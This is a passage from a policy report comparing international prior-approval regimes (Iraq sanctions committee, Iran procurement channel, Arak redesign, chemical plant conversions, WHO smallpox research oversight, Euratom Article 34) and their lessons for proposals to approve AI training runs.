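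Physical danger does not explain all of Iran's refusals, though it is a good reason to keep inspectors out of a damaged tunnel. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, so nobody would have had to enter the plant. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that escaped the attacks of June 2025, but in the months before its report of June 2026 its inspectors had access only to those at Bushehr. Iran admitted them to Bushehr even though an attack that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

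The security argument against giving the Agency design information is harder to dismiss, because the information shows where a plant is and how it is laid out, which an attacker would also want to know. The Agency can promise to keep the drawings confidential, but it cannot protect the plant. The attacks of 2025 struck sites that Iran had declared and inspectors had visited, so a government that fears an attack may conclude that declaring a plant will not protect it. Iran had already cited the threat of bombing as its reason for secrecy at Fordow. But such secrecy makes other governments more suspicious and may make an attack more likely.

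If Iran had followed the modified Code 3.1, it would have sent the Agency the Isfahan plant's location and preliminary design when it decided to build. The Agency would then have known where to look after the bombing, and it might have visited during construction, before the war prevented visits. It still could not have refused permission for the plant or stopped the bombing.

### Planning for inspectors from the first drawings

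In countries that cooperate, the Agency can influence a design without any power to approve it, through the voluntary practice of safeguards by design.

Many of the changes are small. A camera needs a clear view of the hatch through which fuel leaves a reactor, as well as power, light and a cable to carry its data out of the building. An architect can easily include the cable in the original drawings. Adding it after the concrete has set and the national regulator has licensed the building may require drilling through a safety barrier and applying for permission to do so. Designers can also reduce the number of routes by which fuel can leave.

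Early planning matters most where inspectors will have only one chance to measure. Finland has built a plant to seal used reactor fuel in canisters and a repository to bury them deep in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. Opening a canister to check its contents is impractical after burial, so inspectors have to verify the fuel beforehand and then track each canister underground. Finland brought the Agency into the planning years before the first fuel was due to arrive.

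Reliable measurements of the savings are hard to find, because someone would have to compare two similar plants, only one of which had allowed for inspectors from the start, and record the costs to both the operator and the Agency. The savings could still be worthwhile. If better camera positions saved three days of inspection a year, they would save 180 days over a reactor's 60-year working life, and the operator would also have fewer interruptions.

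The vendor may pay for the extra design work while much of the benefit goes to the Agency and to whoever operates the plant decades later. A vendor that expects to sell many copies of one reactor has more reason to do the work, because it can use the same solution in every copy. If a vendor sees no advantage, it can ignore the Agency's suggestions, and inspectors then have to fit their equipment into the finished building.

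## Approval of dual-use purchases and plant conversions

The IAEA stopped approving the designs of ordinary nuclear plants in 1965, but international bodies have since had the power to refuse approval in narrower cases. A UN committee decided what Iraq could buy abroad after it invaded Kuwait. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran created a procedure for approving sales to the country and let other governments help redesign one of its reactors. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention need permission to convert a former weapons plant to civilian use.

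### The sanctions committee for Iraq

In August 1990 Security Council Resolution 661 banned most trade with Iraq and gave oversight of the ban to a committee of all 15 Council members, known as the 661 Committee. The following year the Council offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months to pay for food and medicine. Iraq rejected the offer as too limited and as an infringement of its sovereignty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). In 1996 it accepted a larger version, the "oil-for-food" programme, which ran until 2003. The UN kept the oil money in an account that Iraq could not draw on, but Iraq chose its own suppliers and negotiated the contracts.

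The UN Security Council's *Procedures to be employed by the Security Council Committee* (1996) required the exporting state to apply on the seller's behalf and to attach the contract. UN staff checked the price and whether the goods were on an approved list of supplies. The committee then had two business days to object to food or medicine and seven days to object to other civilian goods. If no member objected, the sale went ahead. For food and medicine, the committee decided only whether the UN account would pay, and the exporter could ship them even if it refused payment. The committee could forbid shipments of all other goods.

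A single member could block a contract or place it on "hold" while asking for more information, because the committee had adopted a unanimity rule at its second meeting. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of an investigation set up by the UN, notes that the minutes do not make clear why the members chose this rule, which the Security Council itself does not follow. The 1996 procedures set no time limit on holds.

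Every member had the right to object to contracts, but few had the staff to review them. The United States assigned about 60 people from several agencies to this work and was responsible for about 90% of the holds, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Checks on later use were weak. Border inspectors compared documents and looked at about 7–10% of the goods, and only those that drivers chose to present. UN observers inside Iraq had to travel with government escorts, and a former UN official told GAO that they could not make random spot checks. No UN weapons inspectors were in the country between December 1998 and November 2002. A committee member that doubted whether a pump would go to a waterworks could not rely on anyone to find out later, which gave it a reason to refuse the purchase.

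### Contracts on hold and the humanitarian dispute

Contracts worth more than $2 billion were on hold in October 2000. By late June 2002, the holds covered 2,202 applications worth over $5.4 billion, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003). For comparison, the programme spent about $34.5 billion in total on goods for central and southern Iraq.

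The holds heavily affected services essential to public health. CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions, cited UN data from January 2002 showing that about 30% of electricity and water contracts, by value, were on hold. Benon Sevan, who ran the programme for the UN, complained of "nothing but paralysis" in the committee. He pointed out that some of the held contracts were for computers anyone could buy in Baghdad shops, RFE/RL reported. The Government of Iraq went further in its *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2001), accusing the United States and Britain of holding contracts on "the flimsiest of grounds and pretexts".

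According to UN News, members who placed holds often replied that an application lacked technical specifications or that the goods could have military uses. Exporters were partly responsible for the missing specifications, since they could have supplied them. Defenders of the committee could also point to the programme's achievements despite the holds. The UN reported that average daily calorie intake almost doubled and malnutrition among children under five fell by more than half.

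A shortage of money also limited deliveries. In February 2002, approved applications worth $1.6 billion were waiting for funds, and another $5.32 billion in applications were on hold. Sevan's office told the United Nations that lifting every hold would have left the programme $6.9 billion short, the sum of these two figures. Most of the held goods could not have arrived soon even if the committee had approved everything. The holds still mattered because they affected which goods Iraq received with the money it had, and a generator may be useless without a spare part that is on hold.

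### The Goods Review List of 2002

In May 2002 the Security Council stopped requiring diplomats to review every contract for exports to Iraq and introduced a list of dual-use goods to check applications against. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) sets out the new procedure. The exporting state or a UN agency still submitted the application, which had to include complete technical specifications. UN staff registered it within ten working days. Experts from the IAEA and from UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate for Iraq's non-nuclear weapons, then had ten working days to check it against the list. If they did nothing in that time, the application counted as approved.

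Arms remained banned outright, but other goods needed a decision from the committee only if they were on the list. If the experts found a listed item, the exporting state had ten working days to ask them to reconsider. The application then went to the committee, which had another ten working days. Here too, silence counted as approval. The committee could approve the sale, attach conditions, refuse, or ask for more information, and a state could appeal against a refusal if it had new facts.

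If nobody asked questions, an application for unlisted goods took at most four weeks (20 working days). An application for listed goods took about eight weeks without an appeal. A question from the experts suspended the time limit. The exporter then had 90 days to answer before the UN set the application aside, and another 90 before it lapsed.

After the change, UNMOVIC and the IAEA tested the earlier holds by reassessing 1,860 of the held applications against the list. They found no listed items in 969 of them (52%), worth over $1.6 billion, and the UN approved these. At the end of 2002 the experts still had questions about another 753, worth almost $2.6 billion. This supports the critics, since more than half of the reassessed applications contained nothing that the Council now considered worth reviewing. It does not prove that every hold was unreasonable when a member placed it, because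 the list was a political compromise and members had earlier worked without one. The unanswered questions show that some of the delay moved from the diplomats to the experts.

In the first six months the experts found listed items in only 193 applications, about 4% of those they had reviewed. Most of the items were heavy vehicles, and others were veterinary vaccines, respirators and corrosion-resistant pumps. The committee finished work on 74 of these applications and rejected 53. The Council amended the list in December and planned further reviews every few months (UN Security Council, 2002), but the American-led invasion of March 2003 soon ended the arrangement.

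### The procurement channel for Iran

Iran reached its 2015 nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agreement allowed Iran to buy listed nuclear and dual-use goods, but the Security Council had to approve each sale in advance. This approval process, known as the "procurement channel", also covered dual-use goods for civilian industries unrelated to nuclear energy.

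The exporting state applied to the Council, according to *Information on the Procurement Channel* by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The Council passed the proposal to a working group of the seven governments, coordinated by a European official. Iran therefore had a seat in the body that reviewed its purchases. The group could recommend only approval or disapproval (EEAS (2016)), so it lacked the formal option of approving a sale with conditions, which the Iraq committee had after 2002.

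Under Annex IV of the agreement, each participant had 20 working days to respond and could ask for ten more. If nobody objected, the working group recommended approval. An objection normally led to a recommendation against the sale, unless at least two participants took the case to a higher commission, which decided by consensus. The group's recommendation took effect unless the Security Council passed a resolution against it within five working days. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so the recommendation was almost always final in practice. Reviews took 42 to 58 calendar days, with an average of 47, according to *The JCPOA Procurement Channel*, an account by the Vienna research centre VCDNP of a discussion among officials who ran the channel.

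For later checks, the agreement required Iran to give the IAEA access to the places where it used specifically nuclear goods and to let the exporting state verify the use of dual-use goods.

Few states used the channel. In the first half-year it received one application, which the exporting state withdrew. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, asked whether the channel was "an empty facade". The next report listed five proposals (UN Security Council (2016)). The number of proposals rose to ten (UN Security Council (2017)) and then 13 (UN Security Council (2018)), before falling to five in a report by the JCPOA Joint Commission and three in late 2020 (UN Security Council (2020)). The table gives the outcomes of new proposals in these six half-years.

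| Half-year | New proposals | Recommended for approval | Withdrawn | Still under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2016 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second half of 2016 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| First half of 2017 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| First half of 2018 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Second half of 2018 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Second half of 2020 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only refusal in these reports concerned one of the three proposals still under review in mid-2018. The exporting state withdrew the other two. Some withdrawn proposals may otherwise have been refused, because a government that expects a refusal has a reason to withdraw its proposal quietly. Some proposals were minor. In early 2017, two were for equipment that the exporter only wanted to display at an exhibition in Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*.

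The low numbers have at least two possible explanations. Companies may have had little interest in selling these goods to Iran, particularly after the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and began to restore its sanctions. Some sales may also have gone ahead without an application. The number of proposals can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because it includes only sellers who obeyed the rule.

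The procurement channel no longer has a legal basis, though states disagree about which UN restrictions, if any, still apply to Iran. The channel depended on Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the resolution's procedure for restoring the earlier UN sanctions. They say that these sanctions, including the bans on nuclear-related sales to Iran, returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China reject this and say that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, as its text provided, and that the UN restrictions ended with it.

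### The redesign of the Arak reactor

The same agreement went much further at Arak, where Iran was building a research reactor. Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but its spent fuel would also have contained plutonium well suited to weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Iran had refused to send the IAEA updated plans of the reactor during their dispute over design information, and provided them only in February 2014. A year later, other governments were negotiating over the reactor's design.

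The original reactor would have run on natural uranium at a thermal power of 40 megawatts (MW), with heavy water to slow the neutrons. Almost all natural uranium is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons. A reactor of this kind makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it produces over a day. If it ran at full power for 250 days a year, it would make:

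*40 MW × 250 days × 0.9 g = 9,000 g, or 9 kg a year*

That is slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

The new design kept the heavy water but limited the power to 20 MW and used uranium enriched to 3.67%. Halving the power halves the plutonium produced if nothing else changes. The enriched fuel reduces it further because the reactor needs less uranium to produce the same heat, so less uranium-238 is exposed to neutrons. The fuel can also stay in the reactor longer, so more plutonium-240 builds up and makes the plutonium less suitable for weapons. Common estimates for the redesigned reactor are about 1 kg of plutonium a year, so it would need around eight years to make one significant quantity. Iran also agreed to send the used fuel abroad, so that the plutonium would not accumulate in the country.

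Iran kept ownership of the reactor and managed the project. It submitted the designs of the reactor and its fuel to a joint commission of the parties to the agreement, which had to approve the final version before construction could start. The commission decided by consensus, so any member government could block approval, and a lack of response did not count as approval. A smaller group led by China and the United States worked with Iranian engineers on the design, and Britain took over the American role after 2018.

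Once governments had accepted the design for Arak, they let suppliers sell parts for it without using the procurement channel. Suppliers only had to give ten days' notice and be able to verify how Iran used the goods, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel*.

Iran first carried out the irreversible step, and by January 2016 it had removed the reactor's original core vessel and filled it with concrete, which the IAEA confirmed. The rebuilding was much slower. Iran began operating part of the cooling system in late 2019, but in 2020 the United States ended the sanctions waivers that had protected foreign companies working on the project. The reactor was still unfinished and contained no nuclear material when Israel bombed it in June 2025. The redesign prevented Iran from completing the more dangerous reactor, but because the new one never operated, nobody has been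 able to measure how much plutonium it would have made.

### Converting chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy the plants where they made chemical weapons. A member may ask to convert a plant to peaceful use instead, but only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". Since the plant already exists, the advance approval is for its new use.

A state that wants to convert a plant must send the OPCW a detailed justification and a conversion plan that includes what the plant will make. The OPCW's Director-General reports on the request after an inspection, its Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the conference of all member states decides. If a member objects, interested states consult for up to 90 days to seek a solution. The conference then decides, if necessary by a two-thirds majority, so one government alone can delay a conversion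 but not prevent it. If the request is not approved, the state must destroy the plant.

The Convention's rules are meant to make conversion hard to undo. The state has to destroy the equipment specially designed for weapons, and the converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons production than an ordinary chemical factory. Inspectors have a right of access at any time for ten years after the OPCW certifies the conversion, and the Executive Council then decides what further checks are needed. These visits are in addition to the routine inspections of civilian chemical plants. If a state converts a plant only temporarily, to destroy weapons there, the OPCW requires it to say from the start how and when it will destroy the plant too.

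Fourteen states declared 97 former production plants, according to the United Nations. By the end of 2018 they had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23. Libya joined the Convention in 2004, after the original deadline for conversions had passed, and wanted to use a plant at Rabta to make medicines for malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS. The members amended the deadline to allow this.

### Delay, evasion and political refusals

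The procedures differed most in who could refuse and in what happened when nobody answered.

| Procedure | Who could refuse | Effect of silence | Imposed or agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1996 rules | Any committee member | Approval | Sanctions imposed, oil-for-food terms negotiated |
| Iraq, 2002 list | Any committee member, for listed goods | Approval | Imposed by the Security Council |
| Iran procurement channel | In most cases, any member of the working group | Approval | Agreed with Iran, binding on all exporting states |
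| Arak redesign | Any party to the agreement | No approval | Agreed, after years of sanctions |
| Conversion of chemical weapons plants | The conference of member states | No approval | Agreed by every member of the Convention |

A short deadline did not by itself prevent delay. The 1996 rules for Iraq had the shortest deadlines, but a member could avoid them by placing a hold. The Iran channel took weeks by design and kept to its timetable. The harm caused by delay also varied greatly. A delayed generator could leave an Iraqi hospital without power, whereas a state that waited for permission to convert an old nerve agent factory lost little except the income from the new product.

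Evasion was easiest when goods could cross a border outside the procedure. GAO estimates that Iraq earned between $5.7 billion and $8.4 billion by smuggling oil during the programme, and another $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion from illegal commissions and kickbacks on its import contracts. Iraq also used front companies to buy weapons and dual-use goods outside the UN system. Members of the committee knew about the illegal oil trade with Iraq's neighbours but did not stop it, in part because Jordan and Turkey were American allies that depended on it. The committee screened contracts closely for military uses but paid little attention to prices, so contracts that included kickbacks could pass the review. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, but the review of contracts was only one of several pressures on the government, and how much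 it contributed is unknown.

A state could not evade approval in the same way at Arak or at a declared chemical weapons plant, because inspectors knew about the site and could visit it, so it could only build somewhere else. Syria, for instance, declared its chemical plants when it joined the Convention in 2013, but OPCW inspectors kept finding gaps in its account of its programme for years.

Governments used refusals for political purposes most openly over Iraq. Syria's ambassador complained to the Security Council in 2002 that members were blocking contracts for political reasons. The committee also appears to have been strict outside the oil-for-food programme, where it blocked 4,218 of the 8,898 applications it processed in 2002 to supply goods other than food and medicine. But the power to refuse also let a single government stop abuse that others tolerated. From October 2001 the United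 States refused to approve Iraq's oil prices until the oil had been delivered, which left Iraq less room to demand illegal surcharges from buyers. Sevan objected that this made buyers reluctant to sign contracts. Iraqi exports later fell to less than half of their sustainable level, though the committee could not agree on the cause.

In the Iran channel, the main political pressure came from outside the procedure. When the United States left the agreement, it gave up its place in the working group and its power to object to sales there. It could still threaten companies with American sanctions even if the UN had approved their contracts, and it could withdraw its protection from firms working at Arak. Iran had agreed to both procedures and had a vote in them, but the United States was still free to leave. The chemical conversions were less vulnerable to any one government's decisions, because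 the same rules applied to every member and the conference could approve a request over an objection.

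## Approval of dangerous experiments: smallpox research and the Euratom Treaty

International bodies also review some scientific experiments before they begin. Since 1999, the World Health Organization (WHO) has reviewed all research with live variola virus, which causes smallpox, with the cooperation of the two laboratories concerned. Under the Euratom Treaty, a European government must consult the European Commission before "particularly dangerous experiments" take place on its territory. The Commission faced a much harder case in 1995, when France resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific and denied that the rule covered military experiments.

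### The two laboratories and the committee

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. WHO now permits only two laboratories to keep the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. WHO's member states, which meet as the World Health Assembly, have long intended to destroy these stocks but have let the laboratories keep them for research on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests.

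An advisory committee with members from every WHO region oversees this research. It also oversees safety inspections at the two laboratories and the distribution of variola DNA to other researchers, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

### From proposal to inspection

Proposals to use live virus come from the two laboratories. According to Hutson's *Report on work with live variola virus*, a set of slides from about late 2023, CDC scientists must explain why they need live variola and present strong results with related, less dangerous poxviruses, including animal experiments where relevant. A request from the American drug regulator for tests with the real virus can support their case.

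A scientific subcommittee assesses proposals, and the full committee votes every year on all work with live virus. Long projects therefore need renewed support each year. WHO reported that every proposal the subcommittee approved for 2013–2014 was a request to extend existing work.

The main scientific question for reviewers is whether an experiment could use a substitute for live variola, which is often hard to judge. CDC helped a company choose two antibodies for a smallpox treatment. Animal experiments with other poxviruses gave conflicting results, but tests with live variola showed that one candidate worked poorly. In another CDC experiment, some antibodies attached to variola that had been inactivated by radiation but not to the live virus. A diagnostic test using those antibodies might work in development and then miss a real infection.

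After approval, the laboratories report their progress to the committee, which reports to the World Health Assembly each year. WHO also inspects each laboratory every two years. Its inspectors read documents, examine the facility and talk to staff. WHO reports that its inspectors found nothing at CDC in April and May 2026 that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to deal with lesser points. WHO inspected the Russian laboratory in September 2023, according to its *Progress reports* (2025).

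These inspections cover biological safety and security: the building, staff training, emergency plans and protection against theft. They are not designed mainly to check whether scientists kept to an approved research plan, so the committee relies heavily on what the laboratories tell it about that.

### Eight approved projects and an advisory vote

CDC had eight approved proposals in late 2023. Three were for treatments, two for vaccines, two for diagnostic tests, and one for a mouse model of the disease. The committee had just approved one of the vaccine proposals, for an mRNA vaccine. The total excludes the Russian laboratory's proposals and any that the committee refused, so it can't be used to calculate an approval rate.

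The committee's approvals do not always match its general advice. According to WHO (2022), by 2021 the committee had twice formally advised that live variola was no longer needed to develop vaccines or diagnostic tests. Yet in 2023 half of CDC's projects had one of these purposes. Scientists from the two laboratories told the committee that they used live virus only in the last stage of their work. CDC had some evidence that this stage mattered, because one of its tests detected purified variola DNA but missed the whole virus until staff added another chemical. In November 2024 the committee recommended that work on diagnostic tests continue with as little live virus as possible.

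The committee's votes are advice to WHO and have no legal force. The Assembly's resolutions on smallpox carry more political weight, but they are recommendations to governments, and WHO cannot enforce them against the United States or Russia. The laboratories still have good reason to comply, because the Assembly has authorised them to keep the virus only temporarily, and a laboratory that ignored the committee would strengthen the case for destroying its stock. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus and planned its next review for 2029 or earlier.

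### The 2004 vote on genetic engineering

In 2004 the committee voted to let the laboratories genetically engineer variola for the first time. Walgate reported in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that scientists wanted to insert a gene for a green fluorescent marker. Infected cells would then glow, which would help machines test possible drugs more quickly.

Besides the marker, Miller, in *7 recommendations on smallpox*, counted at least six other recommendations, at least two of which some researchers found controversial. One would have allowed laboratories around the world to work with pieces of variola DNA as large as 20% of the genome. The committee also supported putting single variola genes into related poxviruses, so that scientists could study those genes without handling variola itself. The danger was that the added gene might make a milder virus more harmful.

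The World Health Assembly debated the package in May 2005 and did not endorse these gene transfers. The transfers were still "not permitted by WHO" in 2023, according to Hutson, whose slides also mention the risk of accidentally creating a more harmful virus. The committee had judged the experiments scientifically useful, but governments, which had to decide whether the benefit justified the risk to people in their countries, were more cautious.

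### A related virus made from purchased DNA

In January 2018 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta in Canada reported that it had made horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is a relative of variola that is not known to cause serious disease in people. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

The project used no live variola and no variola DNA, so it did not need the committee's approval. Evans described the work to the committee in 2016, after he had made the virus. Critics objected that poxviruses are similar enough for the published method to help somebody make variola. Evans and his supporters replied that scientists already knew such a synthesis was possible, and that the result could lead to a better vaccine. Both claims can be true, but no international body had to weigh them before the experiment. WHO's procedure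 controlled access to variola, so it did not cover the new risk from a technique that scientists could practise on a harmless virus.

DNA synthesis has also become fast. A laboratory in Switzerland received synthetic DNA fragments of the COVID-19 virus on 4 February 2020 and had made the virus by 12 February, before Switzerland reported its first case. Variola would be harder to make because its genome is much longer. The committee discussed the Swiss work in 2021 and saw benefits as well as dangers. A laboratory that can make a virus from its published sequence can start developing tests and vaccines before it receives a sample. The committee had recommended publishing all known variola sequences. WHO notes that completely eliminating a virus would ultimately require removing its sequence from every public and private database.

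### What Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty requires

Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty requires a member state planning a particularly dangerous experiment to take additional health and safety measures, and to obtain the Commission's opinion on them first. If the effects are liable to reach another member state's territory, the European Union text also requires the Commission's "assent", or consent.

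The opinion does not bind the state, and it concerns the safety measures rather than the experiment itself. Only the requirement for assent amounts to approval in advance. The article does not define "particularly dangerous", set a deadline or specify who decides whether an experiment qualifies.

Governments seem to have made little use of the rule before 1995. France had tested nuclear weapons in Polynesia from 1966 to 1991, but the British government told Parliament in 1993 that it knew of no French notifications under Article 34 (Hansard, 1993).

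### The French tests of 1995

In June 1995, France announced a new series of underground tests at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia. The table follows the chronology in *Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v Commission* (1995), an order by the president of the Court of First Instance in a case about the tests.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | France announces the tests |
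| 25 August | French and Commission experts meet |
| 5 September | First test |
| 6 September | The Commission's president says he cannot yet tell whether Article 34 applies |
| 18–29 September | Three Commission officials visit Polynesia |
| 1 October | Second test |
| 17 October | The Commission receives further information from France |
| 23 October | The Commission decides that Article 34 does not apply |
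| 27 October | Third test |

The Commission was partly responsible for its late start. The Independent reported that the Commission's experts had advised sending a team in July, before the tests, but the team left only in September. France also held back what the Commission needed. After the first test, the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, asked France to provide, before any further test, information on safety measures and possible effects in other member states, according to CORDIS's *Commission publishes draft report on French nuclear tests*.

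The French authorities kept the officials out of some monitoring facilities in Polynesia. The officials found conditions generally satisfactory in what they could inspect. Augustin Janssens, who led the visit, later told members of the European Parliament that he could not give "an unreserved view" of the monitoring system without full access, according to European Sources Online's *Data disclosure only fuels nuclear debate*.

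The Commission then interpreted "particularly dangerous" in terms of health, so that an experiment qualifies if it presents a "perceptible risk of significant exposure" to radiation for workers or the public. A nuclear explosion could meet this test in some circumstances, but the Commission concluded that these explosions did not, because radiation would stay within the basic safety standards even in the worst case. It therefore gave neither an opinion nor assent.

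Three residents of Tahiti challenged this decision in court. They argued that the Commission had ignored damage to the sea and the atoll, including landslides that could cause tidal waves or release radioactive material. The Commission replied that the article covered only the effects of radiation on health. This limit mattered because an experiment could crack an atoll without exposing anyone to much radiation that year.

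Politics may also have influenced the outcome. Helm's *Santer backs down over French tests* called the decision a "remarkable retreat" and noted that, hours before the Commission's president explained the decision to Parliament, President Chirac had announced a cut from eight tests to six. This timing does not prove that the two sides had made a bargain. The Commission said it had relied on the new French information, which a nuclear research institute in Karlsruhe had substantiated.

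### Who decided whether the rule applied

The Commission made the formal decision, but France controlled most of the evidence and the timing of the tests. France had carried out two explosions before the Commission decided whether it had any role. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the statement of the Commission on nuclear tests* (1995) expressed regret that the Commission had not given its view before testing began.

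The Tahiti residents asked the court to suspend the Commission's decision. The court's president provisionally accepted that the Commission had made a decision with legal effects when it found that Article 34 did not apply. But he dismissed the request because European law required the residents to show that the decision affected them differently from other people, and they faced the same possible harm as everyone else in Polynesia. People near the tests could still go to a French court, which could refer questions about European law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

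Even a successful challenge would have achieved little. The Commission told the court that it would only have had to reconsider whether Article 34 applied. It also maintained that its assent would not have been necessary even if the tests had been dangerous, because radiation was not liable to reach another member state's territory, the nearest being the British island of Pitcairn, about 800 km away. Tahiti was about 1,200 km away, but it was French, and Article 34 requires only a non-binding opinion from the Commission when a dangerous experiment is liable to affect only the state's own territory.

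The Commission and the European Parliament believed that Article 34 covered military experiments. France denied this in court, and Britain agreed with France (Hansard (1995)). The court's president left the question open.

Ten years later, the European Court of Justice ruled on whether the treaty covered military uses, in a case about a British military reactor in London. The Commission had complained that Britain had not sent it the data on radioactive waste disposal that another article of the treaty required. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the court ruled the treaty "not applicable to uses of nuclear energy for military purposes". On that reading, Article 34 had never applied to the French weapons tests, however dangerous they were.

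### Why the smallpox procedure worked better

WHO's task is manageable because there are only two laboratories, and its inspectors can visit both regularly. France also had very few test sites, which shows that a small number is not enough if the owner will not admit inspectors. WHO could lose this advantage if many laboratories became able to make variola from synthetic DNA.

WHO also benefits from a clear definition. The committee should see any proposal to use live variola, so nobody has to estimate the danger first. Under Article 34, the Commission had to judge how dangerous the tests were before it knew whether it was entitled to review them. But a clear definition can miss new dangers, as it did with horsepox, and a compute threshold for reviewing AI training plans would have the same weakness. A broader rule could cover all experiments that might help someone make a dangerous virus,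 but researchers and reviewers would often disagree about which experiments it included.

The committee's scientific knowledge helps it recognise when live virus is unnecessary, but few people have worked with variola, and many of them work for the laboratories under review. In 2021 WHO made the laboratories' representatives permanent members of the committee. Other members work for governments, and the chair, David Ulaeto, is a scientist at a British defence laboratory (WHO). These connections do not show that anyone has voted improperly, but they make it useful that an assembly of governments, most of which have no smallpox laboratory of their own, has the final say on contested research, as it did in 2005.

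## What approval of an AI training run would involve

No international body approves AI training runs, but researchers have proposed procedures for doing so. The most detailed is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop progress towards AI far more capable than people. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compare earlier proposals and recommend a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national regulators and adds an international agency modelled on the IAEA.

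Training a large model usually takes more than one computation. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text and other data. In post-training, the developer adapts the model, often through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the computation makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Using the finished model, which is called inference, also requires computation.

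### What the developer would submit

The MIRI draft requires all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP before a run starts. Staff of the treaty's technical body would examine this material under supervision, at the data centre or through a secure link, and a log would record what they looked at. The staff could ask for more documents and refuse the run if the developer did not give them enough access.

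Belfield's version is closer to an application to build a nuclear power plant. The developer would describe the capabilities and risks it expects, its security, and its plans for testing the model. An application that combined the two versions might look like this.

| Part of the application | What reviewers could ask |
|---|---|
| Computation | Does the estimate fit the size of the model, the data and the chips? |
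| Data | Does it include material that teaches a dangerous skill? |
| Method and code | Are the techniques ones that reviewers already understand? |
| Expected capabilities | What could smaller or earlier models of the same kind do? |
| Security | Who could copy the model, and what would stop a thief? |
| Conditions for stopping | Which test results would make the developer halt the run? |

The computation is the easiest part to check. For the usual kind of language model, engineers use an approximation in which the parameters are the model's internal numbers and a token is a word or part of a word:

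*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed*

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run should take about 35 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice. If the developer has reserved the chips for four months, reviewers would want to know what the rest of the time is for.

The data is much harder to review. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need more than 60,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, so reviewers would have to rely on samples and automated searches.

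Security has to be in place before the run produces a model worth stealing, because nobody can recall a stolen model. Belfield cites a scale from the research organisation RAND with five levels of protection. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal staff. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached that level. A strict reviewer would therefore have refused every frontier run at the time for inadequate security alone.

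It also makes sense to agree in advance on the conditions for stopping a run. A developer that has already spent most of its budget on a run has a strong reason to explain away a bad test result, and can do so more easily if nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as one.

### Who decides, and what power they have to refuse

The three proposals give the decision to different people.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield |
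|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Approval from 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | A compute threshold for rigorous oversight | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time |
| Who decides | Inspectors from the United States and China | A network of national AI safety institutes | National regulators using shared standards |
| Power to refuse | Either country can refuse before the start | The network can pause development | Regulators could eventually refuse before the start |

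Under the MIRI draft, inspectors representing the United States and China would be present at the data centre, and both sides would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The draft's article on training gives them few other criteria, and either side can withhold approval or demand changes. Any one member of the sanctions committee for Iraq could block a contract, and that committee's record shows how such a power can be used for political ends.

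Belfield proposes introducing approval gradually. Companies would first notify their government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need the regulator's consent, as they already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. The run would not go ahead unless regulators were satisfied that the risks were low enough. The international agency would set common standards and monitor whether countries followed them. States without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

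Scholefield and colleagues emphasize the power to stop development more than permission to start it. Their proposed treaty would require audits of the models and of the developer's information security and management. Safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

The thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000 because the proposals have different aims. Sixteen H100 chips, a common type in 2025, cost about $500,000 in total and could reach 10²² FLOP in roughly a week. The MIRI procedure would therefore apply to many small companies and university groups. Belfield wants to regulate only the largest developers, which he expected to carry out runs above his threshold once or twice a year.

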